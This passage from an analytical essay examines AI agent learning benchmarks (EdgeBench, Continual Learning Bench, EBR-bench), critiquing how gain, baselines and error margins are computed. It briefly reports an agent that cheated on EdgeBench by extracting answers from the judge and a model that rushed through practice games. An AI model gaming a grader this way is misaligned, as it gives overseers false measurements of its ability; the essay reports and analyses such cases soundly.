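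Agents can also stop making progress in very long sessions. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents worked in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. At first the agents improved faster than independent attempts would have, but they fell behind as the sessions grew. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar failure in their own run of CORAL, an existing system. Its last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions used no tools at all. Restarting the agents didn't help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

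*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing AI research, explains that memory helps when it preserves something a new agent would struggle to rediscover in the time left, but hurts when it ties the agent to a direction that a fresh start would improve on.

The length of the short attempts matters too. According to *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that develop control programs for robots, whether to split a fixed budget depends on how long the model takes to reach its first success. If that takes three hours, six two-hour attempts will all fail, while a 12-hour run may do well even if the agent learns little afterward. ByteDance tried only one way of dividing the 12 hours, so the 6.9-point gap might have been smaller with three four-hour attempts.

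### Does learning speed double every three months?

ByteDance also claims that the best agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It defines learning speed as the points an agent gains in two hours. To reduce the effect of what models already know, it used 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored similarly, averaging 6.87 with a spread of 0.97. It tested models released between September 2025 and May 2026, and fitted a trend to the top two at each release date.

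The gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.5 in April. Eightfold is three doublings, so this comparison alone gives a doubling time of about 74 days. Doubling every three months would have produced about a fivefold rise in that time. The two doubling times are compatible because the trend line also includes the second-best models, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of models.

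An eightfold rise also depends heavily on how little GPT-5-Codex, the first model, gained. Scores can't exceed 100, so if GPT-5.5 gained eight times as much, GPT-5-Codex gained at most about 12 points. If the gains were 3 and 24 points, for example, a few lucky runs that raised GPT-5-Codex's gain to 4 would have made the rise sixfold.

Points gained in two hours are also an awkward measure of learning speed. In the earlier example, with a ceiling of 60 and β = 1, if t_mid falls from 16 hours to two, the agent learns eight times as fast, but its score after two hours rises from 6.7 to 30, only 4.5 times as high. If t_mid halves again, to one hour, the score rises by just a third. A model with a higher ceiling would also gain more points in two hours without reaching its ceiling any sooner. Since the scale ends at 100, the gain can't keep doubling for long.

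Despite these caveats, newer models clearly gain far more in two hours than those of September 2025 did. ByteDance also checked whether the newer models were simply submitting more often, and found that a larger share of their submissions set a new best score. But the larger gains don't establish that newer models learn faster.

### Equal scores, unequal knowledge

Two models can get the same first score even if one learned much more about the subject in training. Suppose models A and B both attempt the groundwater task and score almost nothing because they submit a file in the wrong format. Only A was trained on the equations for how pollution spreads through soil. After the judge reports the error, both fix the format, and A's score jumps. The comparison counts that jump as learning during the task, though nearly all of it comes from training.

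This is a particular risk when the first scores are as low as 6.87, because near the bottom of the scale a model that knows nothing and one that has made a single mistake get similar scores. Some knowledge also becomes useful only after the first attempt. For example, knowing how to profile a slow program doesn't help until there is a program to profile. The newer models probably have more of both kinds of knowledge, since developers train them heavily on long coding tasks.

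Matching first scores is still better than comparing final scores, because it removes the most obvious head starts. A stronger test would be to repeat the restart comparison for every generation of models and check whether the benefit of experience grows. ByteDance reports that comparison only for Opus 4.8, so for the other models it is unclear how much of the two-hour gain would have come from repeated attempts alone.

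### What hours measure

EdgeBench measures experience in hours, but agents can get different amounts of experience in an hour. Zhang and colleagues point out that wall-clock time depends on how fast a company serves its model, how long the evaluator takes and how much overhead the software adds. An agent that works in parallel with copies of itself also does much more in an hour than one that works alone. If a company doubled the speed of its servers, its model would seem to learn faster on EdgeBench even if the model itself hadn't changed.

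Outages can have the opposite effect. GPT-5.4 had many more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour, which may have lowered its later scores. ByteDance considers this a fair part of the test because customers would face the same interruptions. That is reasonable for someone choosing a service, but it makes the curve a worse measure of how well the model learns.

When agents can stop early, a curve over time reflects both how well they work and how long they choose to work. On AutoLab, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 typically stopped after about a fifth of their allotted time. Zheng and colleagues rank them sixth and seventh of seven models by improvement per hour of budget, but first and second by improvement per hour of actual work. The second ranking somewhat overstates how well they work, because improvement is usually fastest near the start. EdgeBench avoids this problem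 by making agents use all their time.

Zhang and colleagues measure experience in tokens instead, which removes the effect of server speed, but the length of the budget still affects which system comes out ahead. On four FrontierSWE tasks, their own system trailed the best competitor on each task after 175 million tokens, a quarter of the budget, and led on all four after the full 700 million. Most of these results come from a single run per system, so the exact margins are uncertain.

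METR's RE-Bench had shown a similar reversal between agents and human experts in 2024. It gave both the same AI research tasks and compared their results at several time budgets. The agents were ahead when time was short, but the experts overtook them when both had longer. A score taken only at two hours would have suggested that the agents were better researchers, and one taken only at the longest budget would have hidden their early lead. Zheng and colleagues also report that the best way to divide time between attempts varied by agent.

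Two years later, people still had an advantage over long periods in some settings. *EdgeBench* describes a 2026 study of a coding contest in which agents levelled off while strong human competitors kept improving. ByteDance warns against extrapolating the humans' progress, because what looks like steady improvement may be the early part of a longer S-curve. We can't tell from EdgeBench whether people or agents would be ahead at hour 12, because its average of 57.2 hours is the experts' total working time and doesn't show how their scores rose along the way.

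## Continual Learning Bench: the same agent with and without its past

Researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Snorkel AI released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. (CL-bench is a different benchmark.) They run each agent with its accumulated experience and again without it, and count the difference as learning. To remove the experience, they wipe the agent's memory between problems, whereas EdgeBench relied on fresh restarts. The idea is simple and sound, but several of the published comparisons depend on control runs that the researchers carried out only once.

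### Six sequences with something to discover

The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences, each from a different domain.

| Sequence | Problems | What the agent does | What it can discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | plays hands against one opponent at a time | each opponent's fixed strategy |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | maps the radio channels in use | transmitters that fall silent for long periods |
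| Database Exploration | 40 | answers questions about an unfamiliar database | how the tables store their data |
| Cohort Studies | 20 | estimates patients' survival from medical studies | factors that affect survival in every study |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | fixes bugs in two Python projects | where the code is and how to test it |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | forecasts demand for furniture | stable growth rates for products and cities |

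Asawa and colleagues admit a sequence only if it meets three criteria. The first is headroom, where a new agent scores well below the maximum because it lacks facts about the environment that no model could have learned in training. The second is a hidden structure that the problems share, so discovering it on one helps with the next. The third is a way to learn, such as error messages or test results that reveal part of the structure. Two or three experts in the field also review each sequence for realism.

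These criteria rule out simply joining problems from an existing benchmark. In an August talk, Asawa gave the example of a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem helps little with the second.

Some sequences meet the criteria better than others. The two Python projects, tablib and tenacity, are public, so a model may already know them from training. In Cohort Studies, the agent never sees its score and can find its mistakes only by comparing one study with another.

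### A database that changes halfway

In Database Exploration, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews. Nobody tells it how the database is organised. The column names are abbreviations, such as "vrf" for verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If it uses q queries and answers correctly, its reward is

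reward = 1 − q ÷ 15

A wrong answer earns nothing.

Suppose a question asks how many verified purchases there were in electronics. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and earns 0.93. An agent without that memory might need three queries and earn 0.80. The two extra queries lower the reward by only 0.13, while mistaking cents for dollars on another question would reduce it to zero. In the published learning curves, the best agent often earns zero without its memory but not with it. Much of the benefit of experience therefore comes from avoiding wrong answers, although the benchmark describes this reward as a measure of efficiency.

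After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column of updated prices to Electronics but keep the old one, so an agent that reuses an old price query will get a plausible but outdated answer. They also remove some rows from a table about musical instruments, add "_legacy" to its name, and create a new table to replace it. According to Asawa, the agent learns that a migration has happened and finds out when its answers are wrong. It still has to work out which of its old facts are still true.

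### Gain and normalised gain

Asawa and colleagues define gain on a problem as the agent's reward with its accumulated experience minus the same agent's reward on the same problem without it. The sequences use different units, from big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) to the share of a radio band identified correctly. To combine them, the researchers divide the gain by the most the agent could have gained:

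normalised gain = (with − without) ÷ (maximum − without)

If an agent averages 40 with its experience and 20 without, and the maximum is 100, it has gained 20 of a possible 80 points, or 25%. The overall figure is the plain average of the six sequences.

The maximum in Database Exploration is what an agent would score if it answered every question correctly without any queries. Not even a perfect learner could do that on the first question, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that the agent learned a quarter of what it could have. Snorkel AI is still working on human results for comparison.

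The benchmark also reports normalised reward, which measures how well the agent did overall. Its formula replaces the agent's own score without experience with a fixed reference, the score of GPT-5.4 with no memory:

normalised reward = (with − reference) ÷ (maximum − reference)

With a reference of 30, the agent in the example would get 10 ÷ 70, or 14%. A fixed reference puts all agents on the same scale, and their scores don't change when someone adds a new agent. Subtracting each agent's own baseline would just give the gain again, with no credit for starting out strong. An agent that scores below the reference, GPT-5.4 without memory, gets a negative score.

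### Two forerunners from 2025

Two benchmarks from the previous year also gave models related problems in sequence. *EvaLearn* (Dou and colleagues, 2025) has 648 problems in 182 sequences, each devoted to one type of task, such as logical reasoning or summarisation. Its measures of improvement include the slope of accuracy along the sequence, the position of the first correct answer, the average number of correct answers in a row, and the accuracy after the first few problems.

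All of these measures come from the sequential run alone. The slope rises if the later problems are easier, and it is zero for a model that gets everything right. A strong model also tends to give its first correct answer early, even if it learns nothing. Dou and colleagues compare overall accuracy in the sequential run with accuracy when models solve the problems separately, but they don't subtract the separate result from the improvement measures. Their sequences also don't contain invented facts that a model could know only from earlier problems.

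*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. It varies how many of the agent's past successes appear in its context, and the setting with none is a version of the memory wipe. But its tasks are built around named skills, such as SQL and Bash commands, which models already know from training. Past successes may also help by showing the agent the expected format. Separating that effect from learning about the environment would require another control, in which the agent sees irrelevant successes in the same format.

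Comparing agents with and without experience is becoming more common. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five sequences of 100 tasks each and reports the difference between doing them in order and doing them independently. The independent runs are a necessary control because the benchmark orders its tasks partly by difficulty.

### Plain context against dedicated memory

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and harness. The simplest harness keeps the whole conversation in the model's context. The notepad harness has the model write and revise its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts as the agent works and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after every problem. Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compact it when necessary.

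| Harness | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $50 |
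| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15 |

(The margins are 95% intervals. Codex has none because most of its results come from a single run.)

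The highest gain was 25.4%, from Sonnet 4.6 with plain context. With GPT-5.4, plain context had a higher gain than Codex, ACE and the notepad, and tied with Mem0. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain context. So none of the more elaborate systems clearly beat leaving everything in the context. ACE also cost over three times as much as plain context with the same model.

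Calculations from the published totals show that the best agent's gain varied widely between sequences. It was 71% in Sales Prediction, between 23% and 25% in the spectrum, codebase and database sequences, 7% in Cohort Studies and 3% in poker. The 12 forecasts in Sales Prediction account for nearly half of the agent's overall gain.

Sales Prediction is also a doubtful test of memory systems. The released software keeps the agent's files between forecasts and encourages the agent to save code and notes there. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (*Routed Continual Learning*, 2026) object that this gives every agent a second memory outside the system under test. The gain therefore includes the benefit of keeping a working forecasting program, and an agent with a poor memory system can make up for it by saving files.

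Experience can also make an agent perform worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad won only 115 big blinds when it had its past notes, compared with 317 without them.

### A reversal that depends on one sequence

With the notepad, Sonnet 4.6 has a lower reward than GPT-5.4 (3.5% versus 8.0%) but a much higher gain (18.2% versus 7.8%). By these figures, GPT-5.4 did the work better, but Sonnet learned more from it. Gain is meant to reveal this kind of difference, which also separates Agents A and B in the hypothetical example at the start.

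In this case, however, the difference in gain comes entirely from Cohort Studies. Without that sequence, the average gains are 18.6% for Sonnet and 19.0% for GPT-5.4. In Cohort Studies, the GPT-5.4 notepad agent scored a total of 1.38 without its memory and 0.48 with it. In the four other harnesses, GPT-5.4 scored between 0.38 and 0.99 without memory. The notepad may have made the agent worse at combining studies, or the agent may have had an unusually lucky run without memory, which would make its gain look too low.

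### How much noise there is in a gain

Gain is the difference between two noisy measurements. If their noise is independent and equal in variance, gain has twice the variance of either measurement, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide.

The published error margins treat each agent's score without experience as exact. Asawa and colleagues ran each agent five times with its experience but only once without it, reasoning that the order of the problems can't affect an agent that forgets each one. They are right about order, but the agent's result on any problem can still vary by chance.

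The effect could be large. If one run has variance v, the average of five has variance v/5. Subtracting a single run adds another v, which makes the total variance six times as large and the margin of error about 2.4 times as wide. The best agent's gain would then be 25.4%, with a margin of 9 points instead of 3.6. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an agent with no memory can't carry an early mistake through the rest of the sequence, so its runs may vary less.

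Without memory, the five GPT-5.4 agents should all perform about equally well, and in the spectrum sequence they did. But in poker their winnings ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds, and in Codebase Adaptation their total rewards ranged from 8.1 to 10.0. Some of that variation may come from differences between the harnesses, such as the instructions they give the model, and some of it is luck.

These baselines affect the comparison between memory systems. The fixed reference for reward is GPT-5.4's score with plain context and no memory, so the reward column also shows each GPT-5.4 agent's gain over that shared baseline. By this measure, Mem0's gain falls from 20.2% to 15.1%, and Codex's falls from 14.6% to 6.6%. Mem0's tie with plain context therefore comes from its own lower baseline. That baseline is the right one to use if Mem0 really makes GPT-5.4 weaker when it has nothing to retrieve,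 but the shared baseline is better if the lower score was due to chance.

The published margins of error leave several ranks uncertain. The best agent leads Mem0 by 5.2 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Its lead of nearly 17 points over ACE is clear. The results give much stronger support to the claim that these memory systems did not beat plain context than to any exact ranking.

### A weak start leaves more to gain

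An agent can also have a high gain because it starts badly. Suppose two agents both reach 60 out of 100 with experience. Without it, one scores 20 and the other 50, so their normalised gains are 50% and 20%. The first may have learned more, but perhaps it only had to discover something the second already knew.

Dividing by the remaining headroom partly corrects for this. An agent that improves from 80 to 90 gets a normalised gain of 50%, while one that improves from 20 to 30 gets 12.5%. But this assumes that a given fraction of the headroom is equally hard to achieve wherever the agent starts. In practice, the last mistakes are often much harder to fix than the first. In his talk, Asawa accepted that a weak agent can look good on gain.

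### Keeping old knowledge and taking in new

Two agents may achieve the same gain in different ways. One may retain what it knows when conditions change, while the other may forget it but adapt quickly. Researchers call retaining knowledge stability and adapting quickly plasticity. Asawa and colleagues try to separate the two by dividing each sequence into stages, such as before and after the database migration.

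The first problem of a stage counts towards stability, because the agent has only knowledge from earlier stages to work with. All the other problems count towards plasticity. Each part is weighted by its share of the problems, so the two add up to the normalised gain:

part = share of problems × average gain on those problems ÷ (maximum − without)

Suppose a sequence has two stages of five problems, with a maximum score of 100 and an average score of 20 without memory. Experience adds nothing on the first problem of the first stage, 10 points on the first problem of the second stage, and 30 points on each of the other eight. The first problems gain an average of 5 points, so the stability part is 0.2 × 5 ÷ 80, or 1.25%. The plasticity part is 0.8 × 30 ÷ 80, or 30%. If the agent had misapplied its old knowledge at the start of the second stage, the stability part could have been negative.

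By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad was the most stable agent. Plain context and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

The split between stability and plasticity is rough. Only 20 of the 301 problems begin a stage, and six of those are the first in their sequence, when the agent has no experience. The stability figures therefore rest on 14 problems per run. The plasticity figures also include some benefit from old knowledge. If an agent uses a fact from question 5 to answer question 30, after the migration, the benefit counts as plasticity even though the agent has retained the fact for 25 questions.

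The researchers' examples show how hard the two are to tell apart. In one, an agent forecasting sales scored 0.945 out of 1, decided it had predicted too many king-size beds for New York, and submitted a flat five-year forecast. A year later it decided it had predicted too few and forecast growth of about 16% a year. The researchers call this a failure of stability because the agent let the latest result override what it knew about long-run demand.

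In the other example, an agent in its fifteenth medical study had to estimate survival for 28 unidentified groups of patients. It decided the groups came from "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimates, ignoring relevant evidence from earlier studies. The researchers call this a failure of plasticity, but the agent's mistake was failing to use old knowledge.

### Newer memory systems and models

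In November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still listed the same 12 agents, but their totals had changed without explanation. Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with plain context were now tied for the highest gain, at 24.1%. The reversal between the two notepad agents had disappeared, and the Sonnet agent led on both reward (13.2% against 10.4%) and gain (18.2% against 15.6%).

Other researchers have tested new agents on the same problems. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, first looked into why stored memories do harm. They removed one stored claim at a time from four existing memory systems and compared the agent's later scores with and without it. Between 12% and 33% of the claims, depending on the system and the sequence, clearly lowered later scores, while only about 2.5% would appear to do so by chance.

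RIKA, the paper's own system, is stricter about what it stores. If the agent has seen in a table that a column holds order amounts, RIKA stores that fact at once. If the agent has only inferred a general rule, such as that pending orders never count as revenue, RIKA waits until further problems support it. With GPT-5.4, RIKA had a normalised reward of 23.2%, compared with 18.3% for plain context. It also came first with three other models, so a dedicated memory system can beat plain context.

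Huang and Ma say they averaged five runs without memory for each baseline, which would be an improvement on the original single run. But their GPT-5.4 results for plain context match the June figures to three decimal places on five of the six sequences, so they probably reused the published runs for that model. The exception is Cohort Studies, where they report −0.028 per problem and the June figure was 0.048. That sequence or its scoring may have changed since June, which could also explain the leaderboard's new totals.

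Philip and colleagues, at Meta, tested newer models and made the problems harder to learn from by shuffling the six sequences together with 97 customer-service problems from a banking benchmark, while preserving the order within each sequence. The table gives normalised rewards as percentages.

| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate histories and a choice of memory system |
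|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0 | 16.8 | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 40.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −5.5 | −3.0 | 21.1 | 21.3 |

With one shared history, the average gain was only 1.5%. When a language model sorted the problems into groups, each with its own history, the gain rose to 22.2%, and when the model also chose a memory system for each group, the gain rose to 28.0%. Plain context therefore succeeded in June partly because the researchers had already separated the sequences. These scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's, because they include the banking problems and because Philip and colleagues fixed faults in the sales and codebase sequences.

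The shared history may have done badly partly because it had less space, not only because it contained irrelevant material. Each history could hold 100,000 tokens, so the agents with several histories could keep far more in total. The agent with a single history may have run out of space and lost useful experience.

Without memory, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by nearly 12 points. This seems to conflict with Asawa's headroom criterion, that a stronger model should not do better on the benchmark unless it also learns better. The banking problems, one-seventh of the score, can hardly account for the whole gap. Comparing each agent with its own baseline is therefore still necessary.

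### One score for accuracy, effort and cost

Bajaj (2026), in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, argues that a single gain figure combines things that can move in different directions, and that sequences of a few dozen problems are too short. In his case study, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 174 questions about a Formula 1 database, either in a fresh chat each time or in one continuing chat. These are the results for the last 40 questions:

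| | Fresh chats (three runs) | One continuing chat |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per question | 4.6 to 5.6 | 0.95 |
| Correct answers | 10 or 11 | 13 |
| Cost | $1.09 to $1.18 | $3.56 |

Experience eliminated most of Luna's queries but barely improved its accuracy, and it tripled the cost because the model had to reread an ever longer conversation. Asawa and colleagues report the total cost alongside the gain, but not how the cost rises during a run.

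Bajaj's evidence that longer sequences reveal more learning is weaker. The continuing chat used 69% fewer queries than one of the fresh-chat runs over the first 40 questions, and 83% fewer over the last 40. But in that chat, Luna needed only about one query by the second question. The difference grew mainly because the fresh chats needed more queries later on, 5.6 per question instead of 4.0, which suggests that the later questions were harder. On this database, a sequence of 40 questions would have shown nearly all of the learning but missed most of the rise in cost.

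## EBR-bench: does practice at a board game help?

EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, has an agent play the opening of the same board game ten times to see whether it improves with practice. Continual Learning Bench instead gives an agent different problems that share hidden facts. In EBR-bench the agent can read the rules before it starts, so unlike in ARC-AGI-3, it mainly has to learn how to play well. At launch, the leading models didn't seem to improve at all. Several now do, but Epoch has since changed the scoring, the memory settings and the game, which makes early and late results hard to compare.

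### Why Earthborne Rangers

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes missions. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's main page, gives three reasons for choosing the game. It is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. It consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that reads images badly can still play well. It also requires decisions on two levels: building a deck before the game and using it well each turn.

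A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days, and the benchmark covers the first five. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play those five days, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. Within the five days, a player can complete up to 21 objectives, a mix of missions, rewards and notable events. The agent has the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but it has to discover which achievements count.

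A single playthrough is so long that the harness compacts the agent's conversation several times. Epoch AI encourages the agent to write notes in a folder, because notes are its only dependable way to keep specific details after a compaction. The compaction summaries may also preserve some lessons.

### The headline score and the learning score

A run normally consists of ten playthroughs. The agent knows from the start that the first eight are practice and only the last two count. The headline score is the better of the last two scores, averaged over several runs.

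A high headline score could come from practice or from skill the model had before its first game. To separate them, Epoch AI also runs models with only two playthroughs, both of which count:

learning score = better of the last two playthroughs in a long run − better of the two in a two-playthrough run

This is a good control because the agent knows in both cases that its result counts, so it has the same reason to try hard. Each number in the subtraction is also the better of two results, so luck raises both by about the same amount.

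Taking the better of two results favours erratic play, though. An agent that always completes 10 objectives scores 10. An agent that is equally likely to complete 6 or 14 has the same average but an expected score of 12, because it has a three-in-four chance of getting at least one 14. If practice led an agent to take more risks without improving its average result, its learning score would still rise.

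The score also misses anything an agent learns very quickly, as two hypothetical agents show:

| | Two-playthrough run | Last two of ten | Headline score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 3, 4 | 9, 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Agent F | 6, 12 | 11, 12 | 12 | 0 |

Agent F doubled its score between its first and second playthroughs, probably by learning. The control run includes that improvement, so the subtraction removes it from the learning score. EdgeBench's two-hour restarts had the same limitation. The learning score is also a plain number of objectives and, unlike normalised gain, doesn't adjust for how much room an agent had left to improve.

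### July 2026: no visible improvement

Epoch introduced the learning score at the end of July. At launch, it only looked for a rise in scores during a run. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but they were already better in their first games. Epoch had only one to three runs per model, so it could have missed a small improvement.

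The models' main tactical weakness was managing fatigue, which is the loss of cards from the top of the player's deck when an obstacle or hostile creature harms them. The day ends when the deck runs out, so the deck serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
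| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula, in which a 24-card deck loses one card each round plus whatever fatigue takes:

rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

By this formula, a model that halved its fatigue would get about four more rounds a day to pursue objectives. An expert deals with threats first, using few resources, whereas the models often went straight for the objective and lost cards as a result.

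They also made poor use of the practice games. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice as many objectives as the weakest, so a sensible player would try many decks while nothing is at stake. Even a coarse count gives 32 types of deck, but each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. Newer models didn't try a wider range. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

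Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. In Crafter, GPT-4 could play sensibly from written rules alone, but here the models had both the rules and the advice and still played far worse than an expert. So failing to discover the right lessons was only part of their problem. The small gain was also partly due to how the guide was written, because a later version with step-by-step instructions raised scores by more.

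### People can't forget the game

From mid-July to mid-August, Epoch AI had people play under nearly the same conditions. It recruited 15 participants through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and two dropped out early. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for a headline score of at least 10 and 50% for at least 15. They had ten playthroughs, but could finish early if they declared in advance that their next two would count. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

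An evaluator can restart a model as often as they like with the same prior competence each time, but a person who has played the game can't become a beginner again. Epoch therefore measures a person's improvement as their better score in the final two playthroughs minus their better score in the first two.

This may exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew that their first games didn't count. Suppose someone could complete six objectives from the start, but spends the first two games exploring, completes only three, and later reaches 12. Epoch's method for people gives a learning score of 9, while its method for models would give 6. Epoch read the game records and saw nobody treating the early games as throwaway, but people who played them seriously could still have taken more risks than they would have with a bonus at stake.

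At least one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasted practice games. In a 30-playthrough run at launch, it ended games 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the games that counted. An evaluator who used those four games as the baseline would have concluded that the model had learned a lot.

Other features of the human study may bias its results in either direction. Some participants already knew Earthborne Rangers and had less to learn, which would lower the average improvement. The results also exclude two participants who dropped out, which would raise the average improvement if they were struggling.

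Epoch could have avoided the problem by giving some people two playthroughs and others ten, then comparing the groups. But that would have taken many more people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of five objectives, splitting 13 participants into groups of six and seven would give a margin of error of about 5.5 objectives, which is larger than any learning score Epoch had reported for models by October.

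### GPT-6 Astra finds a card

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than earlier models. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the work of one of the benchmark's researchers, Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one "overpowered" card. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's strategy, such as limiting fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had also played the card, but without discovering how much they could do with it.

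On 22 September, Epoch banned the card and removed every mention of it from the game and the reference files, so agents can't learn that it existed.

Whether Astra's trick counts as learning depends on how it found the trick. Any agent can look up what a card does, so Astra may have seen how powerful the card was as soon as it read the text. In that case it was reasoning well from the rules and would have done just as well in a run of two playthroughs. If it needed several games to notice the card's power, the improvement came from experience and counts as within-run learning. Comparing runs of two and ten playthroughs with the card allowed would show which happened.

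Either way, Astra played by the rules of the game, and the best human participant used the same card. By contrast, the agent that scored 1.000 on EdgeBench's fluid dynamics task cheated by extracting the answers from the judge. Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, calls Astra's discovery "a creative way to break our board game benchmark". Employers usually want people to find shortcuts like this. A new clerk who discovers that one form replaces a week of paperwork has learned something valuable about the job.

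Epoch AI accepts that the approach was legitimate, but banned it because it wants the benchmark to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". There is also a good statistical case for the ban. If one discovery is worth most of the points, a learning score depends mainly on whether the agent happened to make that discovery, and an agent that already has 21 out of 21 can't show further improvement.

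### The cost of changing the rules

Changing a benchmark after an agent does well on it is still risky. If designers ban every winning strategy once an agent finds it, no agent can get lasting credit for finding one. The ban seems defensible here because it follows from what Epoch set out to measure, and because Epoch plans to keep running new models with the card allowed. However, Epoch doesn't show those results in the benchmark's charts. Showing both scores side by side would let readers decide how much the trick should count.

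The ban also makes scores less comparable. Epoch AI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without the card, but older models' scores predate the ban. Epoch expects those scores to be unaffected, because banning the card made no significant difference to several other strong models. That is plausible for models that never understood the card, although a test with few runs could miss an effect of about one objective.

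The comparison with people is more doubtful. Epoch collected the human scores before the ban, and its top participant used the card, so in a chart that compares new models with that participant, only the human had the card.

On the same day, Epoch introduced a harness in which one agent can direct up to four helpers, each playing its own game. Epoch had seen models repeat the same strategies and wanted to know whether helpers would explore more widely. They may, but playing in parallel leaves fewer chances to build on earlier games. Eight practice games played four at a time make only two rounds, and a helper can't use lessons from another helper's unfinished game. Epoch keeps these results off the leaderboard, which ranks agents that play alone.

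### Learning scores since the summer

In July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero, which Epoch AI blames on poor note-taking. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two to three more.

Epoch gives these figures without margins of error, which are probably wide. In September it cut the runs in its larger experiments from ten to five to make room for more kinds of experiment. If an agent's results had a standard deviation of two objectives between runs, the difference between two five-run averages would have a margin of error of about 2.5 objectives. Chance could then explain a gain of two, but would be unlikely to explain a gain of five. However, the gain of five is the highest result across several models and settings, and the highest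 of many noisy results tends to be partly luck.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives in October, unless that gain came from a special setting and didn't hold under the standard one. If Epoch's way of measuring people exaggerated how much they learned, the three models are even closer to people than the title suggests.

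Models seem to be getting better at learning during a run. In July, Epoch found no sign that this ability had improved over the previous year. A few months later, it had measured gains for several models and seen more capable models take better notes.

### Memory settings that help one model and hurt another

Epoch AI found that scores depended on how long it let the conversation grow before compacting it. In August it compared a threshold of 250,000 tokens with one near each model's limit, which was about 880,000 tokens for OpenAI's models and 950,000 for the others. The table shows how the lower threshold affected the headline score.

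| Model | Change in percentage points | Change in objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
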